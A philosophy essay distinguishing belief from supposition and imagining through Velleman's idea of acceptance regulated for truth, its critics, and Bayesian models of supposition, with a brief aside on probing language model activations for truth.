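# Regulation by Truth and the Difference Between Belief and Supposition

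## Three ways of regarding something as true

Philosophers and psychologists use the word "belief" for the attitude a person has towards whatever she regards as true. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) open their encyclopedia entry, *Belief*, with a definition of this kind, and their examples include the beliefs that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey and that God exists. The definition is a good first approximation, but it is too broad. People also regard things as true when they suppose them for the sake of argument or imagine them, and they need not believe what they suppose or imagine.

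On Friday evening a walker looks at a map and supposes that the ice on a frozen lake will hold, so that she can work out how much time she would save by crossing it. She has no idea how cold the week has been there. On Saturday she drills a hole near the shore, finds that the ice is thick, believes that it will hold, and steps out. On Sunday she tells her children a story in which she flees across the same lake from wolves, and while she tells it she imagines that the ice will hold. She regards it as true on all three days that the ice will hold, but she believes it only on Saturday.

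### Content and attitude

What the walker supposes, believes and imagines is a proposition, which is roughly whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and its German translation are two sentences that express one proposition. A propositional attitude is a mental state of taking some stance towards a proposition. Reports of such states have the form "S A that P", where S stands for a person, A for the attitude and P for a sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives two examples: Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, and Yifeng doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years. The proposition is the content of the state, and either the content or the attitude can change while the other stays fixed. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Imagination in the Western Tradition*, the philosopher Amy Kind gives an example in which only the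 attitude changes: a person may believe, desire, fear or imagine that the gorillas have escaped from the Los Angeles zoo.

The walker's three states share a content in this way. On Saturday she comes to believe exactly what she supposed on Friday. Her supposition has to be that the ice will hold, not that it might, because she draws conclusions from it when planning. It follows from the ice holding that she can be across by noon, but nothing about noon follows from the mere possibility that it will hold.

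Sunday's story is more open to dispute, since one might locate the pretence in the content of a belief. Neil Sinhababu's *Imagination and Belief* describes a proposal of this sort by Peter Langland-Hassan. On this proposal, a child who gives her teddy bears a tea party need not imagine that the bears like tea. She need only believe that the rules of the game require her to act as if they did, which is consistent with her belief that they are toys. Sinhababu answers that the proposal fits pretend behaviour better than it fits daydreams or novels, where people do very little and represent a great deal. That seems right. The walker, for example, is sitting in a chair and following no rules about how to behave on ice.

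Mental pictures do not mark the difference either. In *Imaginative Beliefs*, Joshua Myers separates a state's content and attitude from its format, the way it encodes the content. A photograph and a sentence, for example, have different formats. His main example is a cook, Madelyn, who pictures her leftover soup going into a large container, concludes that it will fit, and reaches for that container. Myers argues that her imagining is itself a belief in the form of images, because it responds to what she can see in the pot and guides what she does. He argues against the alternative, that the picture merely leads her to a separate belief. On either view, a person can picture ice bearing her weight and believe that it will. Myers also points out that a belief and a supposition may share both format and content and differ only in attitude. So imagining, as one of the three attitudes, is what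 a person does in pretence, fantasy or the enjoyment of fiction, with or without images.

### Direction of fit

If the attitudes differ, the difference may lie in how each relates a proposition to the world, which philosophers standardly describe as its direction of fit. On the traditional account, direction of fit depends on whether the mind or the world ought to change when the two disagree. The walker who believes that the ice will hold, and then hears it crack, should change her mind, so belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit. If she merely wants the ice to hold, the crack gives her no reason to stop wanting it. The world fails to match her desire, so desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit.

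Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, objects to this account on the grounds that when an attitude and the world don't match, neither may be at fault. If the walker assumes on Friday that the ice will hold and it won't, neither her assumption nor the lake is at fault, because the two were never supposed to match. Yet her assumption is plainly more like a belief than like a wish. Velleman therefore defines direction of fit by how a person regards the proposition. In the cognitive attitudes she regards it as true. In the conative attitudes, such as desiring, wishing and hoping, she regards it as something to be made true. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, gives a handier version of this contrast, in which the believer treats a proposition as a report of how things are and the desirer treats it as a mandate for how they are to become.

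To believe something is to believe it true, but to desire something is also to desire it true, so the word "true" does not distinguish belief from desire here. Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, conclude that one has to speak of *regarding as* true. Regarding a proposition as true is not a further judgement that the proposition is true. If it were, that judgement would require another, and so on without end.

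By Velleman's definition, belief, supposition and imagining all involve regarding something as true, while desire does not. A reader may object that the storyteller does not regard the ice as *really* sound. Velleman agrees, but replies that "really" picks out one of several ways of regarding something as true, since one can do so seriously, tentatively or fancifully. The word names the difference between Saturday and Sunday without explaining it.

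Lloyd Humberstone, whom Kind mentions, denies that imagining has a direction of fit. Myers reports that theorists typically agree, because someone who imagines takes no stand on whether the content is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* cautions that much of this dispute is about the definition of direction of fit. Idle imagining does seem to lack a direction on the traditional account, while on Velleman's account it has the same direction as belief. Even if imagining has no direction, Myers lists guesses, hypotheses and memories of past episodes among the states that have a mind-to-world direction of fit and are not beliefs. Direction of fit could therefore at most distinguish belief from imagining, and something else would have to distinguish it from guessing, or from Friday's hypothesis about the ice.

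### Acceptance and policy acceptance

Velleman calls what the cognitive attitudes have in common "acceptance." To accept a proposition is to regard it as true in some way, so believing, supposing and imagining are three ways of accepting it.

According to a Harvard seminar handout, *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), he later defined accepting a proposition as, roughly, being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires, wishes and hopes if the proposition were true. For example, a child who imagines that she is an elephant next to a pail of water, and wishes to drink, stretches out her arm (the trunk) towards a chair (the pail). If she were an elephant beside a pail, this would get her the water.

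The handout also includes the obvious objection that adults who imagine a bear on the seminar table do not run for the door. Velleman replies that they also believe there is no bear, and that this belief has a motivating force that counteracts the imagining. But he seems to assume part of what he should explain, that beliefs work together with desires, such as the desire not to be eaten, and not with mere wishes. The plainer notion of acceptance, regarding something as true, does not depend on whether that argument succeeds.

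Other philosophers use the word "acceptance" differently. L. J. Cohen's 1992 definition, which appears in *Mind and Supermind*, makes it a policy of "deeming, positing, or postulating" that something is so, and hence of including it among one's premises for deciding what to do or think in a particular context. Suppose a mountain guide's employer forbids her to rely on the lake until somebody has measured the ice. She plans the day on the premise that the ice will not hold, although after thirty years of living beside the lake she is fairly sure that it will. On Cohen's view, her acceptance is voluntary and all-or-nothing, and it commits her to whatever she sees to follow from the premise, whereas her belief is involuntary, comes in degrees from an inkling to certainty, and carries no such commitment.

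Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, adds that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another. He also holds that such acceptance is neither mere supposition nor mere pretence. The guide fits his description because she has settled what to do. She is not exploring what would follow if the ice were weak, as the walker explored on Friday what would follow if it were strong.

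The name *policy acceptance* distinguishes this notion from Velleman's acceptance. Velleman treats belief as one kind of acceptance, whereas Cohen and Bratman treat belief and policy acceptance as distinct attitudes. On their view, the guide can have a policy of accepting that the ice will not hold while she believes that it will.

### What makes one of the three a belief

The walker accepts the same proposition on all three days, but only Saturday's state is a belief. The difference could be explained by conduct, since the belief leads her to walk out on to the ice, while the supposition and the story do not. It could also be explained by evidence. Beliefs form, change and end in response to signs of whether they are true, which Shah and Velleman call regulation for truth, while a supposition lasts for as long as it is useful. A third explanation is that a norm applies to belief, so that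 a belief is correct if and only if its content is true, while suppositions and stories are not subject to this norm.

Most accounts combine these answers. Myers takes sensitivity to evidence, availability for reasoning and the guidance of action together as the core of belief. Shah and Velleman combine evidence with the norm but leave out conduct, because they think suppositions, and perhaps even imaginings, also dispose people to behave as if the content were true. Several critics think they dropped conduct too soon. Sinhababu observes that children who make mud pies do not usually eat the mud. Neil Van Leeuwen, in *The Motivational Role of Belief*, argues that beliefs have a motivational role that imaginings lack, because what a person believes determines whether and when she acts on what she imagines. The walker may crouch and whisper as the imagined wolves draw near, but she does so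 because she believes that she is at home telling a story.

Grace Helton distinguishes the claim that beliefs do respond to evidence from the claim that they ought to. One could hold that a state which ignores all evidence is still a belief, though a bad one, or that it is not a belief at all, but perhaps a pretence or some kind of delusion. The bare idea of regarding something as true does not settle which view is right.

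A minority of philosophers doubt that a sharp line separates belief from imagination. Kind cites Andy Egan and Susanna Schellenberg, among others, for the view that the two are ends of a continuum with hybrid states in between. Even if the difference is one of degree, we would still want to know what increases as a state moves from imagination towards belief.

### Language models

A language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. It writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text, and predicting again. To make each prediction, the model processes the text through a series of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers for every word, called the word's activation at that layer. Researchers can train a simple classifier, a linear probe, to detect a property of the text from these numbers. To build a probe for truth, they collect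 sentences they know to be true or false, record the activations, and find weights that make the weighted sum of the numbers high for true sentences and low for false ones. If the same weights also separate true from false sentences that the researchers did not use in training, the activations carry information about truth.

A model can output "the ice will hold" in answer to a question about a lake, or as the line of a reckless guide in a story that a user has requested. The content is the same, as it was for the walker on Saturday and Sunday, so the sentence alone does not reveal which case it is. If a probe classes the sentence as true in both settings, it has detected at most a counterpart of acceptance, which assertion and role-play share. If it classes the sentence as true only in the plain answer, the activations distinguish the two settings, but this does not show that they respond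 to evidence. To test that, an experimenter would have to hold the setting fixed, give the model evidence that the ice is thin, and check whether the probe's reading changes.

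## Belief as acceptance regulated for truth

The walker's supposition, her belief and her story share a content, and on Velleman's definition all three are acceptances. In *On the Aim of Belief* (2000), he argued that belief differs from the other two because its purpose is to get the truth right. He first ruled out a natural alternative, that the belief differs from the story in what it leads her to do.

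### The motivational view

Suppose the walker wants to reach the far shore by noon. If she believes that the ice will hold, she will cross, and crossing will get her what she wants if the ice holds. The motivational view of belief generalises from such cases. It holds that to believe p is just to be in a state that disposes one to behave in ways that would satisfy one's desires if p were true.

O'Brien (2005), in *Imagination and the motivational view of belief*, qualifies the motivational view. Perceptions and questions can also lead to action, by first producing a belief. Seeing thick ice may send a walker out onto a lake, but only because it convinces her that the ice is thick. So on this view, a belief has to be a state that disposes a person to act by itself, given a fixed background of desires. The view matters, O'Brien explains, because if it were right, we could say what a belief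 is simply by describing what it makes people do.

Velleman thinks that the view describes acceptance in general and leaves out what is special to belief. Van Leeuwen reconstructs his argument in steps, which come roughly to this:

1. Belief differs from other kinds of acceptance either in what it leads people to do or in how it arises and changes.
2. Belief does not differ from other kinds of acceptance in what it leads people to do.
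3. So belief differs from them in how it arises and changes.
4. The best candidate for that difference is that the processes which form and change beliefs serve to make them true.
5. So being directed at truth is part of what belief is.

Van Leeuwen points out that Velleman never states the opening premise, though the argument needs it. Most of Velleman's paper defends the claim that belief and other kinds of acceptance lead people to do the same things, and most of his critics have attacked that claim.

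### Pretence, fantasy and Hume's cage

Velleman's main example is a child who pretends to be an elephant drinking from a pail. A defender of the motivational view could say that she is acting on ordinary beliefs and desires: she believes that elephants drink by lowering their trunks, and she wants to behave like an elephant. The seminar handout *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* gives three replies from Velleman. First, the motivational explanation makes the child "depressingly unchildlike", because she merely stages an appearance and never enters the fiction. Second, it doesn't explain how children invent new ways of pretending. A child who has never seen an elephant sit down can imagine weighing a ton and discover how she is inclined to sit. Third, children are better than adults at pretending, even though they have a weaker grip on the difference between fact and fiction, which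 would be odd if pretending were a calculated performance.

On Velleman's own explanation, the child's imagining plays the role of a belief and her wish to drink plays the role of a desire. The thought that moves her arm is simply "here is a pail of water".

Velleman finds the same pattern in adults. A man who imagines telling his boss what to do with a report may say the words aloud. Someone who makes a mistake smacks her own head as if it were a faulty machine. In an example from psychoanalysis, a wife unconsciously fantasises that a tablecloth is the sheet from her wedding night, and she arranges it to show a stain because she wishes to prove her husband's potency. Velleman takes his last case from Hume, who describes a man hanging at a great height in a metal cage, trembling although he knows the cage is secure. Velleman adds that the man may also cling to the bars. Van Leeuwen is not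 quite satisfied with this, since the clinging may be a reflex triggered by the sight of the ground.

These cases show that something other than belief can move people, but they show less clearly that imagining moves people in the way belief would. A woman who really believed that her head was a faulty machine would presumably stop hitting it and look for someone to repair it. The child is Velleman's best example, because her pretending is sustained and coherent.

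### O'Brien's objection

O'Brien agrees with Velleman that the child acts on her imaginings and is not trying to fool anyone, but denies that the imaginings have the motivational role of beliefs. A child can daydream about being an elephant without moving. To pretend, she must also want to act out what she imagines and connect the imagined world with the one in which she can move. She has to let her arm stand for a trunk and a chair for a pail, and believe that she has an arm and that the chair is within reach.

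Velleman might reply that the imaginings that motivate the child are already about real things, since she imagines *of this chair* that it is a pail. O'Brien answers that an adult who came to believe that she was an elephant would probably look for a way to resign from her job, break the news to her family and buy a new bed, and that nobody who merely imagines being an elephant feels moved to do any of this. O'Brien also doubts that the child regards it as true that her arm is a trunk, because nothing can be both an arm and a trunk. Her attitude is more like seeing a camel in a cloud. And even if she does regard it as true, it motivates her only with the help of her beliefs about the arm and the chair.

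That last answer is incomplete, because beliefs depend on other beliefs too. The walker's belief that the ice will hold would not take her across if she had no idea where the lake was. But the dependence between imagining and belief runs in only one direction. People often act on their beliefs without imagining anything, but they cannot act out what they imagine without beliefs about where they are and what is around them.

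O'Brien also argues that the general argument goes wrong by treating two dispositions as one. Velleman holds that to regard p as true, in any way, is to be disposed to behave as if p were true, so belief and the other acceptances seem to share a motivational role. But according to O'Brien, "behave as if p were true" covers at least two dispositions. One is to behave as one does when one takes p to be actually true, and the other is to behave *merely* as if p were true, when one does not take it to be actually true. On Saturday the walker steps on to the lake. On Sunday she may slide her feet across the carpet while her children watch. We could describe her both times as behaving as if the ice will hold, but she is doing quite different things.

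Velleman's argument works only if the phrase has the same meaning throughout. If it means behaving as one does when one takes p to be actually true, then imagining is a counterexample to his claim about acceptance in general. If it means behaving merely as if p were true, then the claim is false of belief. So O'Brien rejects the second step in the reconstruction above, that belief and other acceptances lead people to do the same things.

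But O'Brien does not conclude that the motivational view is correct. A creature that does not regard anything as true might still have states, more primitive than beliefs, that steer it towards what it wants so long as their contents are true. She suggests that to regard something as true is to come under norms of rationality, and a state with the right effects on behaviour does not obviously bring a creature under those norms.

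### How belief and imagining guide action

Van Leeuwen asks what Velleman means by "motivational role". If Velleman means all of an attitude's characteristic effects on behaviour, then belief and imagining plainly differ. Suppose Josh inherits one of his uncle's two houses and vividly imagines that he got the other. One is on the coast, with a sea view and a large yard, and the other is inland and has rats. If he inherits the coastal house, he looks for deals on grills and surfboards while imagining rats. If he inherits the inland one, he looks for an exterminator while imagining the sea. In both cases he acts on what he believes.

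By "motivational role", Velleman might instead mean only what the standard formula describes, that an attitude combines with desires to produce behaviour that would satisfy them if its content were true. On this reading, imagining does sometimes have the same motivational role as belief. But it does not follow that belief must differ from imagining in how it arises and changes, because the two may still differ in effects on conduct that the formula leaves out. Van Leeuwen can therefore accept Velleman's claim about motivational role and reject what he infers from it.

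On Van Leeuwen's fuller description, beliefs can guide action in any setting and also determine when imaginings can guide it. He illustrates this with a memory of pretending to fight monsters with sticks in a muddy field. His friend Chris called out that he was stuck, and Van Leeuwen told him to use his magic powers. When Chris answered that he was *really* stuck, Van Leeuwen stopped pretending and went to help him get his boot out of the mud.

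Van Leeuwen makes a similar point about policy acceptance. Shah and Velleman cite Bratman to support the modest claim that at least one other cognitive attitude has belief's motivational role. Van Leeuwen replies with the example of a builder who takes it as given, when drawing up a budget, that materials will be expensive, although he suspects that he will get good deals. The builder relies on this premise in budgeting but not in casual conversation, so its role is narrower than a belief's.

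In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich give imagining even less influence. They posit a separate mental workspace, the Possible World Box, whose representations can have the same contents as beliefs. In Van Leeuwen's summary of their later work, these representations never motivate action directly. A child pretending to be an elephant comes to believe that if she were an elephant beside a pail, she would lower her trunk into it. She also wants to behave similarly, and the belief and desire together produce her movement. Nichols and Stich thus reject Velleman's claim that believing and imagining have the same motivational role, because they deny that imagining has a motivational role of its own.

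Van Leeuwen objects that the theory attributes to people conditional beliefs they do not have. Someone who pretends to be a student with a bad grade might point a pen at the professor and "shoot". The theory seems to imply that he believes he would, or at least might, shoot a professor who gave him a bad grade. Van Leeuwen has pretended to shoot people, but he is confident that he has never believed this about himself. Velleman's complaint that such explanations make children too calculating also applies here. But one can accept both criticisms and still reject Velleman's view, as Van Leeuwen does.

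Belief differs from pretence and imagination in its effects on reasoning as well as on action. In *On the relation between pretense and belief* (2003), Gendler uses the word "quarantining" to describe how children take events in a pretence to have effects only within it. A child who "spills" pretend tea does not expect the table to be wet. Sinhababu notes that if he imagines that he is Spider-Man, and believes that Spider-Man does not exist, he does not conclude that he does not exist. Believing both would push him towards that conclusion. Daydreaming about being Spider-Man also does not usually make him try to shoot webs.

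Velleman replies, as with the imagined bear, that countervailing beliefs block the imagining. Glüer and Wikforss (2013), in *Aiming at Truth*, answer that it is no accident that imaginings come with such beliefs. A child can imagine that a chair is a pail while knowing that it is a chair, but she cannot normally believe that it is a pail while knowing this. If imaginings regularly leave these opposing beliefs in place and beliefs do not, then the two attitudes differ in their effects on conduct after all. Velleman also proposes that adults have learned to inhibit the motivational force of their fantasies. Glüer and Wikforss reply that children already show a clear awareness that they are pretending when pretence begins, at around fifteen months.

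Sinhababu considers the case against Velleman decisive, and it does seem decisive against the claim that imagining and belief play identical roles in motivating action. Some philosophers still defend the weaker claim that imaginings can sometimes motivate action as beliefs do, and *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action* (2026) presents the motivation of pretence as an open problem.

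The argument by elimination fails without the claim of identical roles, though its conclusion may still be true. Van Leeuwen himself suspects that belief aims at truth in some sense, because he doubts that mental states could have content if belief formation did not track truth to some degree. Shah and Velleman no longer rest their case on identical roles. They say in a note that even if belief has a distinctive motivational role, we do not know this merely from having the concept of belief. A functionalist, who defines mental states by their causes and effects, could well disagree. It is hard to see how someone could understand what a belief is without any idea that a person who believes there is a bear in the room will behave differently from one who is imagining it.

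### Acceptance with an aim

Velleman proposes that a believer accepts a proposition in order to accept something true, whereas someone who supposes or imagines it accepts it without that aim. The account therefore has two levels, acceptance and the higher-level purpose that makes it a belief, a supposition or an imagining.

Sometimes a person pursues this aim intentionally. When the walker drills a hole in the ice, she intends to accept that it will hold only if it will. But perception also gives her many beliefs, such as that there is snow on her boots, without her intending anything about them. Small children have beliefs before they have the concept of belief, so they can hardly form intentions about their beliefs. Velleman therefore allows a subpersonal system to pursue the aim. This part of a person's mind forms, revises and drops acceptances in response to evidence, without her directing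 it. Natural selection, upbringing or both may have given it this function. The Harvard handout raises the question of whether anyone ever pursues the aim intentionally. If accepting something is not an action, perhaps nobody can intend to do it.

Velleman appeals to the system's function rather than its performance, so a biased belief can still be a belief. A system can have the function of tracking truth and fail at it, just as a heart can fail to pump blood even though that is its function.

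The handout includes several counterexamples by Rosen, some of which target the claim that aiming at truth is enough for belief. In one of these, a history teacher tells you to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as you can. You imagine that something happened only if it did, and an intention to get things right regulates what you imagine, but your imagining is not a belief. The handout suggests on Velleman's behalf that you are merely forming mental images, which do not count as acceptances. This answer seems incomplete, because you could also imagine the battle by telling yourself the story in words.

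Other counterexamples challenge the claim that belief requires a system designed to track truth. One involves a world that came into existence fifteen years ago, with people who talk and reason as we do. They have had enough time for their thoughts to be about things in their world, but not enough for evolution to have shaped their minds. We would naturally say that they have beliefs, but Velleman would have to deny this because no process has designed their cognitive systems to do anything. Glüer and Wikforss raise the same worry about us, since we know very little about the origins of our own cognitive systems. On Velleman's account, we would have no beliefs if these systems turned out to have some purpose other than tracking truth.

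Velleman thinks this is extremely improbable, based on introspection. When we notice a gap between one of our beliefs and the truth, the belief becomes unsettled and begins to change. Glüer and Wikforss find this largely accurate, but they point out that it describes only how beliefs behave, and a system that evolved to make our actions succeed might produce beliefs that behave in exactly this way. They also note that Velleman calls beliefs "reality-tested", meaning that we are disposed to revise, discard or reclassify them if they are not true. If this disposition is what distinguishes beliefs, we can describe it without mentioning design.

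This seems to me the better way to keep what is right in Velleman's proposal, and it does not depend on the failed argument about conduct. We can observe whether an acceptance responds to evidence, but its evolutionary history is mostly conjecture.

Velleman also considered whether belief might aim at something other than truth. If it aimed at knowledge, a true belief that began as a lucky guess would be incorrect, and if it aimed at practical success, a useful false belief would be correct. He rejected both results, assuming that the aim of belief determines when a belief is correct. By 2005 he had given up that assumption, because Shah had persuaded him that how an attitude is regulated does not necessarily determine how it ought to turn out.

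### Williams on believing at will

The phrase "belief aims at truth" comes from Bernard Williams's *Deciding to Believe* (1973). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used it as a label for three facts: we assess beliefs as true or false, to believe p is to believe that p is true, and to say "I believe that p" is generally to claim, in a qualified way, that p is true. Velleman wanted a feature that only belief has, but the second fact has a parallel in hoping and wishing, since to hope or wish that p is to hope or wish that p were true. He also left out belief's connection with action, which Williams, according to Glüer and Wikforss, thought helps to distinguish belief from other states. If we assume that a man striding onto a bridge does not want to drown, his steps show that he believes the bridge is safe.

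Williams used the aim of belief to explain why people cannot believe things at will. If the walker could decide to believe that the ice will hold, she could acquire the belief whether or not it was true. But belief aims at truth, so she could not see a state she had acquired in this way as a belief about the ice. Sinhababu points out that he can imagine at will that someone is juggling pineapples in front of him, but to believe it he would need evidence, which he could get by hiring a juggler.

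Shah and Velleman argue that people can affirm a proposition in thought arbitrarily, and that the affirmation can leave a lasting acceptance behind, as when someone tells herself a story or adopts an assumption. But an affirmation is a judgement only if she makes it in order to get the answer right, and she cannot do that arbitrarily. They compare this to building a house. Someone who plays with bricks and mortar without caring about shelter is not trying to build a house. They allow an exception for thoughts that make themselves true. If thinking "I will stay calm" is enough to keep someone calm, she can affirm it as she pleases and still be right.

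The Encyclopedia lists several critical discussions of Williams's argument. Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to someone who knows she is taking up a belief regardless of its truth. It does not rule out that a person's wishes affect her beliefs without her noticing.

### Strong and weak regulation

Since wishful thinking occurs, it matters how much control evidence must have over an acceptance for that acceptance to be a belief. On the strong reading of regulation for truth, only evidence and truth-conducive reasoning influence the acceptance. For example, evidence strongly regulates a walker's acceptance that the ice will hold if she accepts it when her measurements show that the ice is thick enough, stops accepting it as soon as they show otherwise, and is never swayed by hope or fear.

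On the weak reading, evidence influences the acceptance, but other things may influence it too. A second walker wants to cross the lake so much that she treats one hole near the shore as proof that the ice is thick everywhere. Her wish helped to produce this conviction. But her acceptance is still weakly regulated for truth, because she would not have formed the conviction if the drill had struck water after an inch, and she gives it up when the ice starts to crack.

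Velleman had already allowed for such cases in 2000. We may have mechanisms that make us too quick to see predators or lead us to overestimate our popularity, but he held that their products are still beliefs as long as truth-seeking mechanisms also have some control over them. Shah and Velleman explicitly adopt the weak notion, on which a belief is an acceptance regulated for truth "at least to some extent", because they think the strong notion would exclude too much. Someone with a phobia may conclude through reasoning that her plane will not crash and still believe that it will. If only evidence could influence a belief, neither her conviction about the plane nor the second walker's conviction about the ice would count as one.

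Shah and Velleman acknowledge that the weak notion of regulation cannot explain why people deliberating about what to believe treat only the truth of the proposition as relevant, so they add a standard of correctness to the concept of belief. Others have asked whether all beliefs are even weakly regulated for truth. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen appeals to weak regulation as something that all beliefs share. Sullivan-Bissett and Bortolotti (2017), in *Fictional Persuasion, Transparency, and the Aim of Belief*, raise a difficulty for this claim, based on experiments in which readers of fiction form beliefs about the real world even after being warned that the stories may contain falsehoods.

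Weak regulation also makes the criterion harder to apply. On the strong reading, a single case in which a wish changed someone's mind would show that her state was not a belief. On the weak reading, we have to look at how the state responds to evidence over a range of cases, and Shah and Velleman do not say how responsive it must be.

Some acceptances that are not beliefs also respond to evidence. Shah and Velleman describe a person who adds up a long column of numbers and gets 1,234. She regards it as true that this is the sum, and she will change her mind if she finds a slip, but she says she won't believe it until she has checked. They classify her state as a hypothesis. They think it differs from a belief because holding a false hypothesis is not incorrect while one is still testing it.

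## What evidence does to a belief and to a supposition

The woman who adds up a column of figures will give up her total if she finds a mistake, although she does not yet believe the total is right. So if regulation for truth is to distinguish beliefs from hypotheses, it has to imply something more specific than that beliefs respond to evidence. We can use probability theory to work out how the same evidence affects a belief and a supposition with the same content.

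### One piece of news, two states

On Saturday, after drilling her hole, the walker is 90 per cent confident that the ice will hold. Call that proposition p. Her odds on p are 9 to 1. A fisherman then tells her that a dog fell through the ice that morning. Call this news e. The ice might still hold for her, since the dog may have found the one weak spot, but the news is ten times likelier if the ice won't hold. Let its probability be 0.5 in that case, and 0.05 if the ice will hold. By Bayes's theorem, her new odds are her old odds multiplied by the ratio of these two figures:

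9/1 × 0.05/0.5 = 9/10

Odds of 9 to 10 correspond to a probability of 9/19, or about 0.47.

Whether she has stopped believing that the ice will hold depends on how belief relates to confidence. In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2021) adopt as a working assumption the Lockean thesis that a person should believe a proposition if and only if her confidence in it reaches some threshold. Philosophers disagree about where the threshold lies, but it has to be above one half, so a confidence of 0.47 is too low for belief.

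Now let the walker have the same opinions, but let her also be supposing, as she did on Friday, that the ice will hold, so that she can time the crossing. Inside the supposition, her confidence in any proposition x is a conditional probability:

P(x | p) = P(x and p) / P(p)

In other words, she sets aside every possibility in which the ice breaks and asks in what share of the rest x is true. When the fisherman gives her his news, she sets aside the possibilities in which no dog fell through as well. Her confidence in p itself is then

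P(p | p and e) = P(p and e) / P(p and e) = 1

The likelihoods do not affect the result, which would be the same if the news were a thousand times likelier on thin ice. Meanwhile, her belief has fallen to 0.47. The two figures do not conflict, because she expressed no opinion about whether the ice will hold when she supposed that it will.

Eva and colleagues treat this as part of what supposing is. They start from the theory of belief revision that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. Under its Success postulate, a person who revises her beliefs to take in a proposition then accepts that proposition. If we read the theory as an account of supposing, a person who did not end up accepting S would hardly have supposed it. The figure of 1 therefore follows from the definition and needs no experimental support. Experiments could show only how well people keep to it, since a person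 may lose track of her supposition or find it too far-fetched to reason from.

The formula gives no answer if the walker sees the ice break under her, because P(p and e) is then zero and the formula divides by it. She cannot go on supposing, in this sense, that the ice will hold while taking it as given that it has broken.

### Evidence inside a supposition

The news doesn't change the supposition, but it can change what follows from it. Let q be the proposition that the walker reaches the far shore by noon, and say P(q | p) is 0.8. If the ice will hold even though a dog fell through it, there is probably a weak patch somewhere on her route, perhaps where a stream runs in, and she will have to walk around it. So her confidence in q, still supposing p, might fall to P(q | p and e) = 0.4.

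The supposition can act as evidence against other things she believes. For example, she may be fairly confident that the valley road is clear, yet doubt it when she supposes that the week was cold enough for thick ice. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson exclude such cases with their Preservation postulate, which requires her to keep all her beliefs under any supposition consistent with them. Eva and colleagues point out that conditional probability allows violations of Preservation when people are less than certain of their beliefs, as they usually are.

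Someone who overheard the walker planning would hear her take in news and change her conclusions, just as a believer does. So the fact that a state updates within a frame is not enough to show that it is a belief. A frame is the setting in which someone puts a proposition forward, such as an argument, a story or a game.

### Who did it?

A reader of a detective novel suspects the butler in chapter four, when the maid finds his bloodstained gloves. In chapter twenty, a railway ticket gives him an alibi, and the reader begins to suspect the doctor. She has changed her mind in response to evidence, much as a detective would, although she knows that there was no murder. This raises the question of what she has changed her mind about.

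She may have revised a belief about the story, and now believe that *in the novel* the butler is the murderer. This belief is true or false depending on what the author wrote, and the gloves are good evidence for it, since authors plant clues for a reason. She still has a belief of this kind after finishing the book, and a year later she can use it to tell a friend the ending. If this is all that changes, her state is an ordinary belief about a work of fiction.

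Or she may have revised an imagining about the crime itself, whose content doesn't include "in the novel". Sinhababu notes that readers imagine the characters and what happens between them instead of the pages in front of them, and she presumably shudders when the butler brings in the tea because she imagines him as a killer. Nichols and Stich propose a mechanism, the UpDater, that changes such states. In Sinhababu's illustration, when a teddy bear at a pretend tea party switches from tea to vodka, the UpDater may add that he will soon be drunk. On this account, an imagining changes as new information comes in, much as a belief does.

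She probably has both a belief about what happens in the novel and an imagining of it, because one can change without the other. Suppose she dislikes the ending and keeps picturing the butler as the killer. She is not mistaken about the crime, because there was no crime. But if she has read the doctor's confession and still believes that the novel makes the butler guilty, she is wrong, and the text gives her a reason to change her mind. The clues bear directly on her belief. Her imagining follows the belief because she is trying to imagine the events as the novel tells them, and she can stop trying.

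A defender of the UpDater could reply that an absorbed reader does not first form a view about the book and then adjust what she imagines. That may well be right, but it wouldn't make her imagining a belief that the butler killed someone. Myers notes that in pretence, imagining typically follows the content of the pretence and guides reasoning and action within it. The reader's imagining is similarly confined to the story, since it doesn't lead her to call the police, and Myers thinks this degree of isolation is incompatible with outright belief.

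### "If he did not" and "if he had not"

After the ice has broken, the walker can no longer suppose in the earlier sense that it will hold, but she can still say that if it had held, she would have been across by noon. Philosophers usually illustrate the difference between these two kinds of supposition with a pair of sentences adapted from Ernest Adams (1970). *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition* considers how a convinced Warrenite, someone who accepts the Warren Commission's finding that Lee Harvey Oswald alone killed President Kennedy, would respond to them. She will probably accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but she may well reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have".

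The first sentence expresses an indicative supposition and the second a subjunctive one, named after the grammatical moods. According to Eva and colleagues, a person making an indicative supposition shifts her opinions to what they would be if she learned the proposition was true. Learning that Oswald was innocent would not make her doubt that Kennedy was shot, so she infers that someone else killed him. In a subjunctive supposition, she asks how things would be if a "local miracle" had made the proposition true. The smallest change that would stop Oswald from killing Kennedy is for him to fire and miss, in which case Kennedy leaves Dallas unharmed.

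The usual model of indicative supposition is conditional probability, which the philosopher James Joyce also uses for what he calls matter-of-fact supposition. The usual model of subjunctive supposition is some version of imaging, a rule David Lewis proposed in 1976. In the simplest version, all the probability of each possibility in which the supposition is false moves to the most similar possibility in which it is true.

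For example, the Warrenite might assign a probability of 0.970 that Oswald killed Kennedy, 0.029 that someone else did, and 0.001 that nobody did, perhaps because the death was staged. She then supposes that Oswald did not kill him.

- By conditional probability, she strikes out the first possibility and scales up the other two in proportion. The probability that someone else killed Kennedy becomes 0.029/0.030, or about 0.97.
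- By imaging, the 0.970 moves to the most similar possibility without Oswald as the killer, in which he misses and nobody kills Kennedy. Kennedy's survival then has a probability of 0.971, and the other killer stays at 0.029.

Conditioning and imaging each make the smallest change in some sense. Lewis observed that conditioning preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining possibilities, while imaging never moves probability to a less similar possibility than it has to.

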